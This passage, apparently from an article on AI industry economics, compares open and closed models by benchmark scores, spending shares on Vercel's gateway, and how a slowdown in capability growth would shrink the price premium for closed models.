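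The size of the lead also varies by task. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 scores 88.3 on a test of computer work in a terminal, and OpenAI's Sol scores 88.8. On professional knowledge work, Fable 5 leads K3 by 92 Elo points, so by the usual formula it would win about 63% of direct comparisons. A bank may pay several times as much for that difference, but a company using a model to sort customer emails probably won't.

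Customers already divide their spending this way. Lorica (2026), in *Six Reasons I Think Open AI Models Will Win*, cites figures from Vercel's gateway for August, when open models accounted for 56% of tokens but 14% of estimated spending. The average closed token therefore cost almost eight times as much as the average open one, compared with about six times in July. Lorica expects open models to prevail, but admits they might end up like Android phones, with most of the users and a minority of the profits.

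Interconnects argues that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models permanently catching up. That argument depends on continued progress. Kyars says the premium for frontier models would disappear if progress stopped, and expects developers to use the time they have to build products that are harder to leave.

Slower progress would be enough to shrink the premium for closed models. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so with open models 4.4 months behind, closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time rose to two years, the same lag would let closed models handle tasks only 14% longer, and few customers would pay several times the price for that.
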